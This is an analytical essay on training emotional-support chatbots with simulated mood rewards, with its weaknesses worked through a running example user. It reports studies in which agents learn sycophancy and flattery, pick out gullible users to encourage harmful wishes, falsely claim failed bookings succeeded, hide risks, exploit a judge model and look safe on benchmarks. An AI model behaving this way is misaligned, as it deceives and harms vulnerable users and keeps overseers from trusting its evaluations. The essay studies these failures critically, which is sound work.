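Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest commercial models at the time, scored 82.4. The best RLVER model kept most of its other abilities, and its score on a set of maths problems fell only from 77.8 to 76.6. Its new skill transferred less well to everyday small talk with simulated users, where its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, compared with Gemini's 83.3.

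Written reasoning added 17.5 points under PPO but only 3.7 under GRPO. Wang and colleagues report that models without written reasoning tended to settle on safe stock lines such as "I'm here for you". They also suggest that PPO can reach higher scores than GRPO, but the evidence is shaky because the paper gives the score of the GRPO version with reasoning as 72.0 in one place and 77.7 in another.

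The researchers then built a stricter simulated user, who never reveals the hidden intention and whose mood improves only after replies that address it. The ordinary user's mood rose after 52.4% of a set of sample replies, and the stricter user's rose after 33.1% of the same set. The next table compares agents trained with PPO on each kind of user.

| Trained with | Written reasoning | Score with ordinary users | Score with stricter users |
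|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Stricter users | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary users | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Stricter users | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with stricter users made the agents worse even at talking to stricter users. Wang and colleagues suggest that a demanding, reserved user gives a weak model too little useful feedback. The untrained model already failed in 76% of its conversations with ordinary users, so it would seldom have succeeded with stricter ones. A warm start is meant to solve this problem of rare rewards.

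The same table shows how much a score depends on the user's temperament. One trained agent scored 79.2 with ordinary users and 59.6 with stricter ones. The experiment doesn't establish which kind is more like Ruth.

### More praise and empathy, little advice

RLVER's prompt tells the model that it is chatting with a friend and that its goal is to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. The prompt does not mention solving the friend's problem.

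To see how the agent's behaviour changed, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in its replies. In the PPO version with reasoning, their measure of how often the agent showed deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.5, and praise also became much more common. Advice stayed below 1.1 on the same measure in every version, and analysis of the problem also stayed rare. The researchers also placed each model on a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), and the PPO version with reasoning moved from −4.5 to about +4.

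Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. They see advice as a low-effort shortcut that the reward stopped the agent from exploiting. They have some evidence for this. Early in training, replies containing advice lowered the user's emotion score by an average of 4 points, but by the end such replies raised the score in the PPO version with reasoning. The agent may have learned to give advice rarely and at better moments.

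A less favourable reading is that the agent learned what its simulated users like. The simulator's instructions define the emotion score as how much the character enjoys the current conversation and engages with it, so the score partly measures engagement. Under the instructions for writing scenarios, the user should also pursue the hidden intention before seeking specific advice. The ordinary user may respond well to general encouragement even when it misses the hidden intention.

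The shortage of advice is more striking given what the simulated users want. Half of the 500 training users want the agent to listen, empathise, praise them or agree that they are blameless. The other half want advice, a critical analysis of the problem, an explanation of someone else's behaviour or help with self-reflection. An agent that served both halves equally well would presumably give advice or analysis fairly often. The published counts probably understate how much guidance the agent gave, because they leave out questions, which can also guide someone's thinking. A language-model judge gave the PPO version without reasoning 3.77 out of 5 for its solutions, more than the PPO version with reasoning, but users of the version without reasoning ended with the lowest mood of the four trained versions.

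Sixty-six of the training users believe they did nothing wrong and want the agent to agree, and the emotion score does not account for whether they are right. Suppose Ruth missed both deadlines because she had hidden a delay from her manager. Telling her she had done nothing wrong would probably raise her score, and bringing up the delay would probably lower it. For users like her, the reward favours sycophancy, which is agreement or endorsement that the evidence does not justify.

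The label "deep empathy" is also broader than it sounds, since it includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life. An AI system has no such life, so it would have to invent the story.

Wang and colleagues argue that explicit scores and a wide range of users protect against reward hacking, and they checked that the agent did not raise its score just by writing longer replies. But flattery can be short, so this check does not rule it out. The agent may have become better both at noticing what upsets people and at telling them what they want to hear, since both raise the emotion score.

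### Changing which users the agent practises on

RLVER trains the agent equally on every scenario, so the agent keeps practising with trusting, talkative users even after it can handle them. In August 2026, Wei, Jiang and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*. They kept the simulated users' stories and hidden intentions but varied how readily the users reveal details, how strongly they express distress and how far they trust the agent, which gave 24 combinations.

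An inner loop trains the agent with GRPO, as in RLVER. An outer loop chooses the manner of the next user. It estimates p, the share of conversations with a given kind of user that end at or above a threshold of 50, and gives that kind a practice score of

B = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½|)

Each kind of user has a practice score, which is 1 if the agent succeeds with them half the time and 0 if it always succeeds or always fails. Suppose it succeeds with 90% of trusting users, 50% of guarded ones and 5% of hostile ones. Their scores are 0.2, 1 and 0.1, so the agent would do about 77% of its practice with guarded users if only this score counted. Guarded users are the most useful because the agent learns most from GRPO when some conversations with the same user go well and others go badly. The full method also adds a bonus for users the agent has seldom met, and picks some users at random so that no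 kind of user disappears from training permanently.

Wei and colleagues applied both their method and RLVER's to a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They also tested the agents on ESC-Eval, a benchmark with different simulated users and a different judge, and asked three people to rate conversations from 100 scenarios.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | SAGE (0–100) | ESC-Eval (0–4) | Human readers (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
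| None | 53.9 | 2.39 | 2.3 |
| RLVER's method | 72.0 | 2.49 | 3.0 |
| 24 manners in equal shares | 69.4 | 2.43 | 2.7 |
| Dual loop | 79.2 | 2.55 | 3.5 |

By coincidence, 72.0 and 79.2 also appear in the original RLVER results, which come from a different model.

The improvement over RLVER on SAGE is probably real, since the worst of three dual-loop training runs (78.1) beat the best of three runs with RLVER's method (73.8). Extra variety did not help by itself, so the gain came from choosing which users to practise on. The RLVER runs differed from one another by up to 3.7 points. Written reasoning added the same amount under GRPO in the original study, so that smaller effect could be chance.

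The dual loop closed about 55% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on SAGE, but only about 10% on ESC-Eval, so much of what the agent learned may be specific to SAGE's users. The human ratings improved a lot, which counts in the method's favour. However, the raters read finished conversations and could see whether the simulated user left grateful or angry, which may have influenced their ratings.

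One sample conversation shows how an agent trained with RLVER's method can make a simulated user feel worse. The user is a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner dismisses her art. She distrusts generic comfort and needs recognition as an artist and help thinking about what she expects from the relationship. Her emotion score starts at 40. The RLVER agent agreed that her partner had ignored her on purpose and echoed her contempt for him, and her score fell to 10. The dual-loop agent talked about the work she puts into her art and what it means to her, and her score rose to 98.

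The simulator penalised the echoing because this user's hidden need was not agreement. A similar reply to one of the 66 users who want to hear that they are blameless might have earned a high score. Wei and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. Their method also still uses the emotion score as the reward, so choosing better simulated users for training can't correct a score that favours the wrong reply.

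### Other ways to use a simulated reaction

A single score at the end of a conversation gives good and bad replies the same credit. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply separately. Its agent helps people complete practical tasks by looking things up in a database. The agent drafts several replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion. Positive emotions count as +1, neutral ones as 0 and negative ones as −1. A reply's emotion advantage is its value minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four replies leaves the user satisfied and the others leave them neutral, the first has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each.

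This comparison removes any recovery that would have happened whatever the agent said. But dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the difference between replies. If one reply satisfies the user and three make them angry, the advantages are still +1.7 and −0.6, although the replies differ much more in their effect on the user.

The emotion advantage accounts for only the next message, so Feng and colleagues added a second reward for completing the user's task. They report that task success and users' sentiment both improved overall. When people used the system, the main differences were in how it repaired misunderstandings, asked for clarification and ended conversations. With a practical task, the developer can check an outcome besides mood. Such an outcome is harder to find when Ruth wants to talk about her manager.

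*Listening to the Echo* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPO, a training method that uses the simulated user's words in place of an emotion score. GPT-4o selected turning points from recorded support conversations as training data, so that stock phrases would not dominate. At each turning point, the agent drafts several replies, and a simulated user writes a reaction to each one. A judge model reads all the replies and reactions together, then ranks the replies and criticises each one. The rankings determine the reward. For the worst reply, the agent also receives the reaction and the criticism, which change the probabilities it gives to each word. Training then moves the probabilities it gives without this feedback towards the revised ones. The agent can therefore learn whether it gave advice too early or dismissed the user's feelings, even though both mistakes might earn the same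 low score.

So far there is little sign that the reactions improve mood. On a benchmark that rates improvement in a simulated user's mood from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.21 before training and 1.26 after RAPO. It scored 1.28 when the researchers replaced the reactions with criteria written in advance by experts. But human readers who compared 50 pairs of conversations preferred full RAPO to that version in 46% of cases, and the rest were ties or losses. The researchers did not test how much the results depend on the choice of simulated user.

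*Echo-N1* computes its reward by adding the verdicts of two trained judge models, without using a simulated user's mood. One judges whether a reply shows more fitting empathy than a reference reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other whether it sounds human. The team first tried an existing language model as the second judge, but the agent learned to exploit it, so the reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. The team's own judge is meant to prevent this, but rewarding an agent for passing as human may encourage people to depend on it.

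The empathy judge uses users' recent messages to infer what they need. The team argues that people often misjudge what kind of comfort they want, and that someone who says they like enthusiasm may prefer calm, practical guidance when stressed. This may well be true, but under this method the user's own opinion no longer counts in the reward.

### A reward that counts a plan

CSTPO, from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, rewards practical progress as well as feeling. After a support conversation, a language model rates the improvement in the user's emotions, E, and the feasibility of the resulting action plan, A, each from 0 to 4. The reward is

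G = (E + A) / 8

A conversation that soothes Ruth completely but leaves her without a plan scores 4 and 0, for a reward of 0.5. A conversation that lifts her mood less but ends with a realistic plan to email her manager might score 3 and 3, for a reward of 0.75.

The simulated user keeps a record of its beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings, and the simulator can return to any earlier moment to try a different reply. This lets CSTPO score the agent's choice of strategy separately from its wording. Suppose the expected reward is 0.55 before a reply and rises to 0.60 once the agent has decided to suggest a small first step, but the wording of the suggestion lowers it to 0.50. CSTPO scores the strategy +0.05 and the wording −0.10, so the agent learns to keep making such suggestions but to phrase them differently.

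This training raised the plan rating of Qwen3-14B from 2.36 to 2.68, while the emotion rating hardly changed, from 2.29 to 2.31. Overall reward rose from 0.582 to 0.624. Unlike RLVER, CSTPO made its agent better at practical help, at least according to the judge, without visibly worsening the user's mood. Ma and colleagues also tested DialogXpert, a 2026 system in which a language model proposes next moves and a Q-learning network selects one, drawing on the user's changing emotions. With GPT-5.5 as its language model, it scored 0.603, almost the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt (0.601).

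Ma and colleagues also used CSTPO to train agents to haggle over prices and to persuade people to donate to charity. The haggling agent got better prices for itself as the buyer, and the share of simulated users who committed to a donation and stood by it rose from 42% to 46%. The method makes an agent better at changing someone's mind, and only the reward determines whether the change serves that person or somebody else. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the risk of undue influence and do not claim that their system is ready for real users.

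### How far a simulated score can stand in for a person

Wang and colleagues call their emotion reward "verifiable", meaning that the simulator derives the score by fixed steps from the persona, the story and the conversation, and explains it in writing. Researchers usually use the word for rewards in maths or code, where a program can check an answer. An emotion score has no correct answer to check against. *Echo-N1* calls empathetic conversation inherently non-verifiable, which seems more accurate, because a consistent score can still be wrong about people. For example, a simulator could consistently add 8 points whenever an agent tells Ruth that nothing is her fault, even if the real Ruth would find the remark patronising.

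Most of the evidence for SAGE's scores concerns consistency. In tests on ten language models, the scores had a correlation of 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire about counselling relationships, but DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire, not people. It based the ratings on the users' private thoughts, which it had written itself while playing the users. When Zhang and colleagues had other models play the users, the rankings of chatbots were similar, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

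In the one check that involved people, four annotators read 100 moments from conversations and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. On average they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another (78.5%). However, they worked from the same information as the simulator, which normally includes the user's hidden intention and the kinds of reply that should raise or lower the user's mood. Their agreement suggests that the simulator applies this information sensibly, but the information could still describe real people poorly. The check also covered only the direction of each mood change, while the reward depends on its size as well.

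Simulated users may not always follow their instructions. Wei and colleagues had a separate model read 120 conversations and infer the three settings that defined each user's manner. It got all three right in only 68.3% of cases. In the rest, either the user departed from its instructions or the model misread its behaviour. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier research found that some simulated users agree too readily or refuse whatever the agent says. When Ma and colleagues tested CSTPO's simulated users, the users responded more strongly as the agent's evidence and proposals became stronger, but a language model rated those responses. Ma and colleagues write that the simulated states are not reliable estimates of what real users think or feel.

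Their study compares a language model's ratings with human preferences. ProCoT is a method in which GPT-5.5 analyses the conversation before replying. The automatic judge rated it above CSTPO for emotional improvement (2.49 against 2.31) and below it for the feasibility of the plan (2.43 against 2.68). Five graduate students compared conversations from the two systems and preferred CSTPO for comfort and ProCoT for suggestions, the opposite of the judge's ranking on both. The students did not rate exactly the same qualities as the judge, and they read the conversations rather than taking part in them. Even so, their preferences suggest that small differences between automatic scores are a poor guide to which agent people will find more helpful.

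Comparing how the same agents perform with simulated and real people is a more direct test. In the earlier experiment on charitable donations, the best agent's lead over its nearest rival shrank when real donors replaced simulated ones. The studies behind SAGE, RLVER, the dual loop, RAPO and CSTPO did not make this comparison for emotions, which would have required people to talk to the agents and report their own feelings.

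A developer could make that comparison before training. A few hundred volunteers could discuss real problems with several agents and rate their mood after each reply. The simulator would then predict each rating from the volunteer's background and the conversation up to that point. If it ranked the agents in the same order as the volunteers did, it could help the developer choose between them. To be useful for training, it must also predict which reply will help a particular person.

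The developer should repeat the comparison with the trained agent. The first comparison could miss the replies that a simulator overrates most, because ordinary agents may seldom produce them, but training will have made them more common. Until such results exist, the developer can test the agent on simulated users from a different framework, as Wei and colleagues did with ESC-Eval. This is an easy way to find out how much of the agent's improvement depends on the users it trained with.

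## How a better affective score can leave the user worse off

Even an unbiased estimate of well-being overrates the replies that training selects. Suppose the estimate P is the real effect of a reply on Ruth's well-being, W, plus an error, E:

P = W + E

Suppose the agent's estimate of a reply's benefit is the sum of the real benefit, W, and an error, E. W and E are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance. The agent drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest estimate. Because W and E vary equally, each contributes half of that estimate on average. With 16 drafts, the chosen reply has an average estimate of 2.5 standard deviations of W, but an average real benefit of only 1.25.

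More generally, the share of the gain in the estimate (P) that reflects a real gain in well-being (W) is the variance of W divided by the variance of P, which equals the squared correlation between the two. For the best speech-based estimate that Koch and colleagues tested, that share would be only about 14%.

Training on such an estimate is inefficient but still helps Ruth, because replies with higher estimates are better on average. It may no longer help her if the estimate is badly wrong about a few replies. Suppose one draft in 1,000 asks Ruth to finish by listing things she is grateful for, and this request gives the draft a score of 10 but has no effect on her well-being.

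| Drafts per message | Average score with the rare reply | Real benefit without the rare reply | Real benefit with the rare reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 10.0 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

With the rare reply, the score keeps rising while the real benefit rises and then falls almost to zero. If the reply harmed Ruth, the benefit would end up below zero. Reinforcement learning can produce the same result without drafting 5,000 replies at once, because each update makes high-scoring replies more common in the next round.

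### Why further training can undo early progress

The same rise and fall can happen without any random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats each policy as a point in a space whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and policies further along that direction earn more. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two rewards disagree, and at zero degrees they rank all policies identically.

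In a simplified example, Ruth will talk for at most ten minutes, which the agent can spend on reassurance or practical help. Each minute of reassurance adds 3 points to her mood score and 1 to her well-being. Each minute of practical help adds 2 to the score and 3 to her well-being. Spending all ten minutes on reassurance would therefore raise her mood score by 10 points more than spending them on practical help, but her well-being by 20 points less.

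| Stage of training | Minutes of reassurance | Minutes of practical help | Mood score | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| All ten minutes in use | 5.6 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 18.8 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

At first, the agent can raise the mood score fastest by giving Ruth more practical help and more reassurance, so her well-being rises too. Once the ten minutes are full, it can raise the score only by replacing practical help with reassurance. Gaining the last 4.4 points of mood score this way lowers her well-being by 8.8 points.

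Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they knew the true reward and could choose how far the proxy differed from it, measured as an angle. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. A drop was more likely when the angle was larger or there was more optimisation. The percentage is a poor guide to how often chatbots will fail, because the rewards were random numbers. But the paper also cites a 2023 experiment on language models, in which quality followed a similar curve as training against a learned reward continued. The curve was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

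The paper's remedy is to stop training early. The developer tracks how much the score rises per unit of change in the policy, and stops once this rate falls below sin θ times its highest possible value, where θ is the largest angle the developer thinks plausible. In Ruth's example, θ is 38 degrees, which gives a threshold of 2.2. The score rises by 3.6 points per unit until the ten minutes are full, then by only 0.7, so training would stop as soon as they were full.

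If θ is large enough, the rule guarantees that the true reward never falls, and it prevented every drop in the experiments. It also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any plausible true reward might fall. Ruth would end at 18.8, although ten minutes of practical help would have brought her to 30. The guarantee fails if the developer sets θ too low, and estimating θ requires a second, better measure of well-being, such as expert judgement, on at least some conversations.

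### Signs of trouble in transcripts and data

A support agent's score can diverge from the user's well-being in at least six ways. Some are easier to see in conversations and others in records kept over weeks.

| Failure | Sign in transcripts | Sign in other data |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words change but the feeling doesn't | Users close with similar upbeat phrases, often because the agent asked for them | Text sentiment rises but occasional self-reports don't |
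| Brief relief postpones a solution | The same problem comes back and the user has taken no new step | Sessions end well, but mood at the start of each session stays flat |
| Sycophancy | The agent's verdict changes when the user states an opinion | The agent makes more errors when a question includes a false belief |
| The agent avoids painful subjects | The user mentions a debt or heavy drinking and the agent moves on | Warnings and follow-up questions become rarer with each version |
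| The agent targets users who are easy to please | The same question gets a different answer when the user's background changes | Averages look good, but a few users get most of the harmful replies |
| Emotional reliance | The user consults the agent on every decision and mentions other people less | Use grows while contact with friends shrinks |

The evidence that users' words can change without their feelings changing is indirect. In the trial of the therapy-based chatbot, text sentiment rose far more than reported mood, but nobody had trained that chatbot to raise sentiment. A developer can test for the problem by rescoring each conversation without the closing messages or the answers to requests for something positive. If most of the gain disappears, the agent has probably learned to elicit cheerful wording.

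No single sign is conclusive. Ruth may mention a friend less often because they have fallen out, or use the agent more because she is having a bad month. Anderson and colleagues also point out that single-session tests reveal little about harms that build up through many small nudges. To detect relief that postpones a solution, a developer has to follow the same people over time.

### Ten good evenings

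Suppose Ruth's mood is 4 when she opens the app and 7 when she leaves, but is back at 4 by the next evening. An agent rewarded for the change in her mood during each session earns 3 points a session, or 30 over ten sessions. Another agent, rewarded the same way, helps her resolve a problem with her manager, and her mood rises to 7 and stays there. This agent earns 3 points in total, even if she returns every evening, because her mood no longer changes during the session.

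The reward leaves out the nine relapses between sessions, which would subtract 27 points. If the developer counted them, both agents would total 3. Even then, the total would not show that one version of Ruth spent most of the time between sessions at 4 and the other at 7.

Under this reward, unlike a gains-only one, the agent never has to upset Ruth. It earns more as long as her relief wears off.

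How strongly training favours the soothing agent depends on the period over which the developer adds up the reward. If the reward is a user's total over a month, the soothing agent earns 30 points and the more useful agent earns 3. If every session is a separate episode, each agent earns 3 points per session. But tackling the problem is often uncomfortable, and if Ruth left that first conversation at 6, the more useful agent would earn only 2. Learning from logs adds another bias. Suppose equal numbers of users talk to each agent, and those who solve their problem don't come back. Ten of every eleven successful sessions in the logs will then come from the soothing agent, so an agent that imitates them will mostly soothe. Weighting users equally, rather than sessions, would correct this.

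Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated a similar problem in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (2026). A simulated person's loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort adds to a running total of harm. They trained some agents to maximise engagement and others to maximise long-term well-being. The engagement-trained agents gave immediate relief without improving the underlying loneliness. This shows that a reward can favour such behaviour if the harm from repeated comfort accumulates, but the simulation assumes that it does. The proxy was also engagement rather than mood, though rewarding an agent for each evening's relief would create a similar incentive, as Ruth's ten sessions show.

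Real people probably vary in how much they resemble the simulated one. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research in which AI companions temporarily eased loneliness, especially for isolated people, because they were available and made users feel heard. Heavy and emotionally dependent use could displace human contact and make loneliness worse, especially for people who already had little support. An agent rewarded for providing relief would therefore be rewarded most often for its conversations with the people most at risk of becoming lonelier.

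Anderson and colleagues describe a press account in which a speculative late-night chat became an all-consuming story over several days, while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. The user asked for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress, but the assistant kept the story going. Individual cases like this can't show how common the problem is or which part of the training caused it.

### Learning what users will approve of

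Experiments with simulated users offer more control. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, on approval from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations of one or two turns, the users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved replies more likely. Another language model played the users, and in the first experiments its instructions made all of them exploitable.

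| Conversation | What led to approval | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish and stop mentioning its consequences |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
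| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, for example, the agent might ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy conversations exploitable. The background text implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the agent learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It could still target these users when their gullibility was not stated in the text.

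A group as small as 2% of users is enough because the agent can tell users apart. Suppose encouraging a harmful wish earns 1 point with an exploitable user and loses 1 point with anyone else. An agent that encouraged such wishes in everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation, so training would stop it. An agent that recognises the 2% can encourage only them, earning the point without losing any with other users. This agent is also hard to catch, because a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no exploitable users.

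None of the safeguards worked reliably. Mixing in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. It did improve the agent's scores on public safety tests, so the agent looked safer than it was.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several sets of instructions, which helped in some settings, but none was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the agent from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the agent learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the blatantly harmful conversations, but the agent still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

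Training often left scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, they matched the original model's. A language model could recognise blatant failures, but only in conversations like those used in training. When the agent wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being, so an agent's reassuring explanation is weak evidence that it is acting well.

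The experiments show what training does when exploitable users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. The advice setting was especially artificial, because harmful choices led to good experiences. A thumbs-up is also a different signal from a mood estimate, but both record the user's immediate reaction, and a user who wants permission to drink may well sound happier after getting it.

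### Warmth and wrong answers

Changing only an agent's tone can also make it sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then asked them questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. In an example from the paper, a user who feels down about everything asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

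The table shows how much the error rate rose after warmth training, in percentage points, depending on what the researchers added to the question.

| Addition to the question | Rise in errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| The user looks up to the model | 5.2 |
| The user is sad | 11.9 |
| The user states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The user states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports rises of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. Sadness matters most for a support agent, because its users are often sad. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of maths and general knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

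Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The change in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, which suggests that warmth caused the damage rather than fine-tuning in general.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models with about eight billion parameters on nearly 16,000 conversations from the same source, and included a version with the original replies. Training on the original replies reduced accuracy at least as much as training on the warm ones. They conclude that most of the damage came from training on conversations unlike the test questions. Another possible cause is that the original replies, which came from an older chatbot, were worse than what the newer models could write.

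Their own further results suggest that warmth still matters. They built a smaller training set that matched the test tasks and wrote two sets of replies to the same prompts, one always warm and the other with a tone that depended on the task. Accuracy mostly held up with both sets. But on a test of honesty under pressure, the always-warm models scored 0.27, 0.22 and 0.55, against 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62 for the models with a varied tone. All three always-warm models also scored lower than they had before this training.

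A small experiment in the same paper comes closer to training on an affective score. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward empathy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that RLVER started from, with extra terms for length and quality. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Factual recall fell from 35% to 29% and the honesty score from 0.26 to 0.20, while maths and medical knowledge held steady. This was a single training run, and the drop in honesty is only seven or eight of 125 questions, so it could be due to chance.

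The two papers suggest that an agent can be kind without becoming less accurate, but they also give developers good reason to test it with sad users who are wrong about something. RLVER's shift towards praise makes that test more urgent, because praise and false agreement can both raise a user's mood.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind in a public product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

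OpenAI attributed this to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and others involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.2 and 1.0. If approval is added to the main reward, the flattering reply wins only when approval has a weight above 0.5. Starting from a weight of zero, two changes that each add 0.3 would pass when tested separately, but together they would raise the weight to 0.6 and the flattering reply would win.

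The checks before release also relied on proxies. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

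OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up reward. The case is still strong evidence that a harmful change can pass a test of whether users like it. A mood estimate might have detected the replies that made people angrier, but it would probably have missed or rewarded the flattery.

### Whether a proxy can be good enough

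A developer can fairly answer that there is no alternative to a proxy. *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (2022), which proposes rewarding robots for signs of human satisfaction, acknowledges that its own reward is a proxy, because nobody can directly observe a reward that captures human values. Proxies also often work. In about four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, true reward did not rise and then fall. In the ten-minute example, training raised Ruth's well-being from 8 to 10 even though the training went on far too long.

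The philosopher Sven Neth takes up this defence in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Neth starts from C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value capture", in which adopting a simple measure distorts what people care about. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but replies that every proxy leaves something out by definition and that a simplified measure can still help people decide. It is harder to say when maximising a proxy makes things worse.

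Neth distinguishes two kinds of loss from maximising a proxy. The first is how far the result falls short of the best possible outcome, and the second is how far it falls below the starting point. In Ruth's example, the best possible outcome has a value of 30, the result 10 and the starting point 8, so the first loss is 20 and the second is −2, a gain of 2. Someone who says that proxies are good enough may mean only that maximising them doesn't make things worse than they were at the start.

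To find out when there is one, Neth examines a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the world has several features that matter, such as Ruth's calm, her friendships and her progress at work. The proxy covers only some of them, and improving any feature uses limited resources. If the proxy covers calm alone, an agent can always gain a little more calm by taking resources from friendships or work. Fully maximising the proxy therefore drives both down to their lowest possible level.

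Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that this eventually does harm under a technical condition called compactness. Neth objects that their result shows harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and that the condition rules out any case with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some feature the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and losing it completely would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. If Ruth's friendships matter that much, maximising her calm must eventually leave her worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

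The condition seems plausible for most people's lives. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) lists several things besides feeling that a conversational agent can affect over time, including a person's thinking skills, relationships and sense of agency. But the conclusion is about the long run, and it depends on the agent having enough control to sacrifice everything the proxy leaves out. A chatbot has less control than that over Ruth's friendships. In the model, calm also always competes with her other interests for resources, whereas in practice a calmer Ruth may find it easier to ring a friend or talk to her manager. Moderate training on a mood score could therefore benefit her for quite some time.

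Neth accepts that a proxy may be fine if nobody optimises it too hard, and suggests stopping when things get worse, then looking for a better proxy. A developer needs less information to follow this advice than to follow Karwowski and colleagues' rule, since they only have to know whether users' lives are getting worse. But the harm may appear months after the training that caused it, and a user's life can get worse for reasons unrelated to the agent. Ruth might lose touch with her friends because she now confides in the agent, or because two of them have moved away.

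## Testing whether users' lives improve

If Ruth drifts away from her friends while using the agent, her records alone can't show whether the agent caused this. A trial can show whether it has that effect on people like her as a group. The developer chooses at random who gets the agent. Friends will then move away about equally often in both groups, and other influences, such as illnesses, promotions and regression to the mean, should even out too. If the groups still differ by more than chance would explain, the agent is the likely cause.

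### Choosing a comparison and an outcome

The comparison group in a trial needs another activity in place of the agent. Otherwise the agent's users may do better only because they expected help, or because they spent ten minutes a day thinking about their problems. The choice of activity determines what the trial can show. Giving the comparison group a diary tests whether the agent is better than writing things down, while giving them a chat about hobbies tests whether discussing problems is better than friendly conversation. If they get the previous version of the agent, the trial tests whether the latest round of training helped users.

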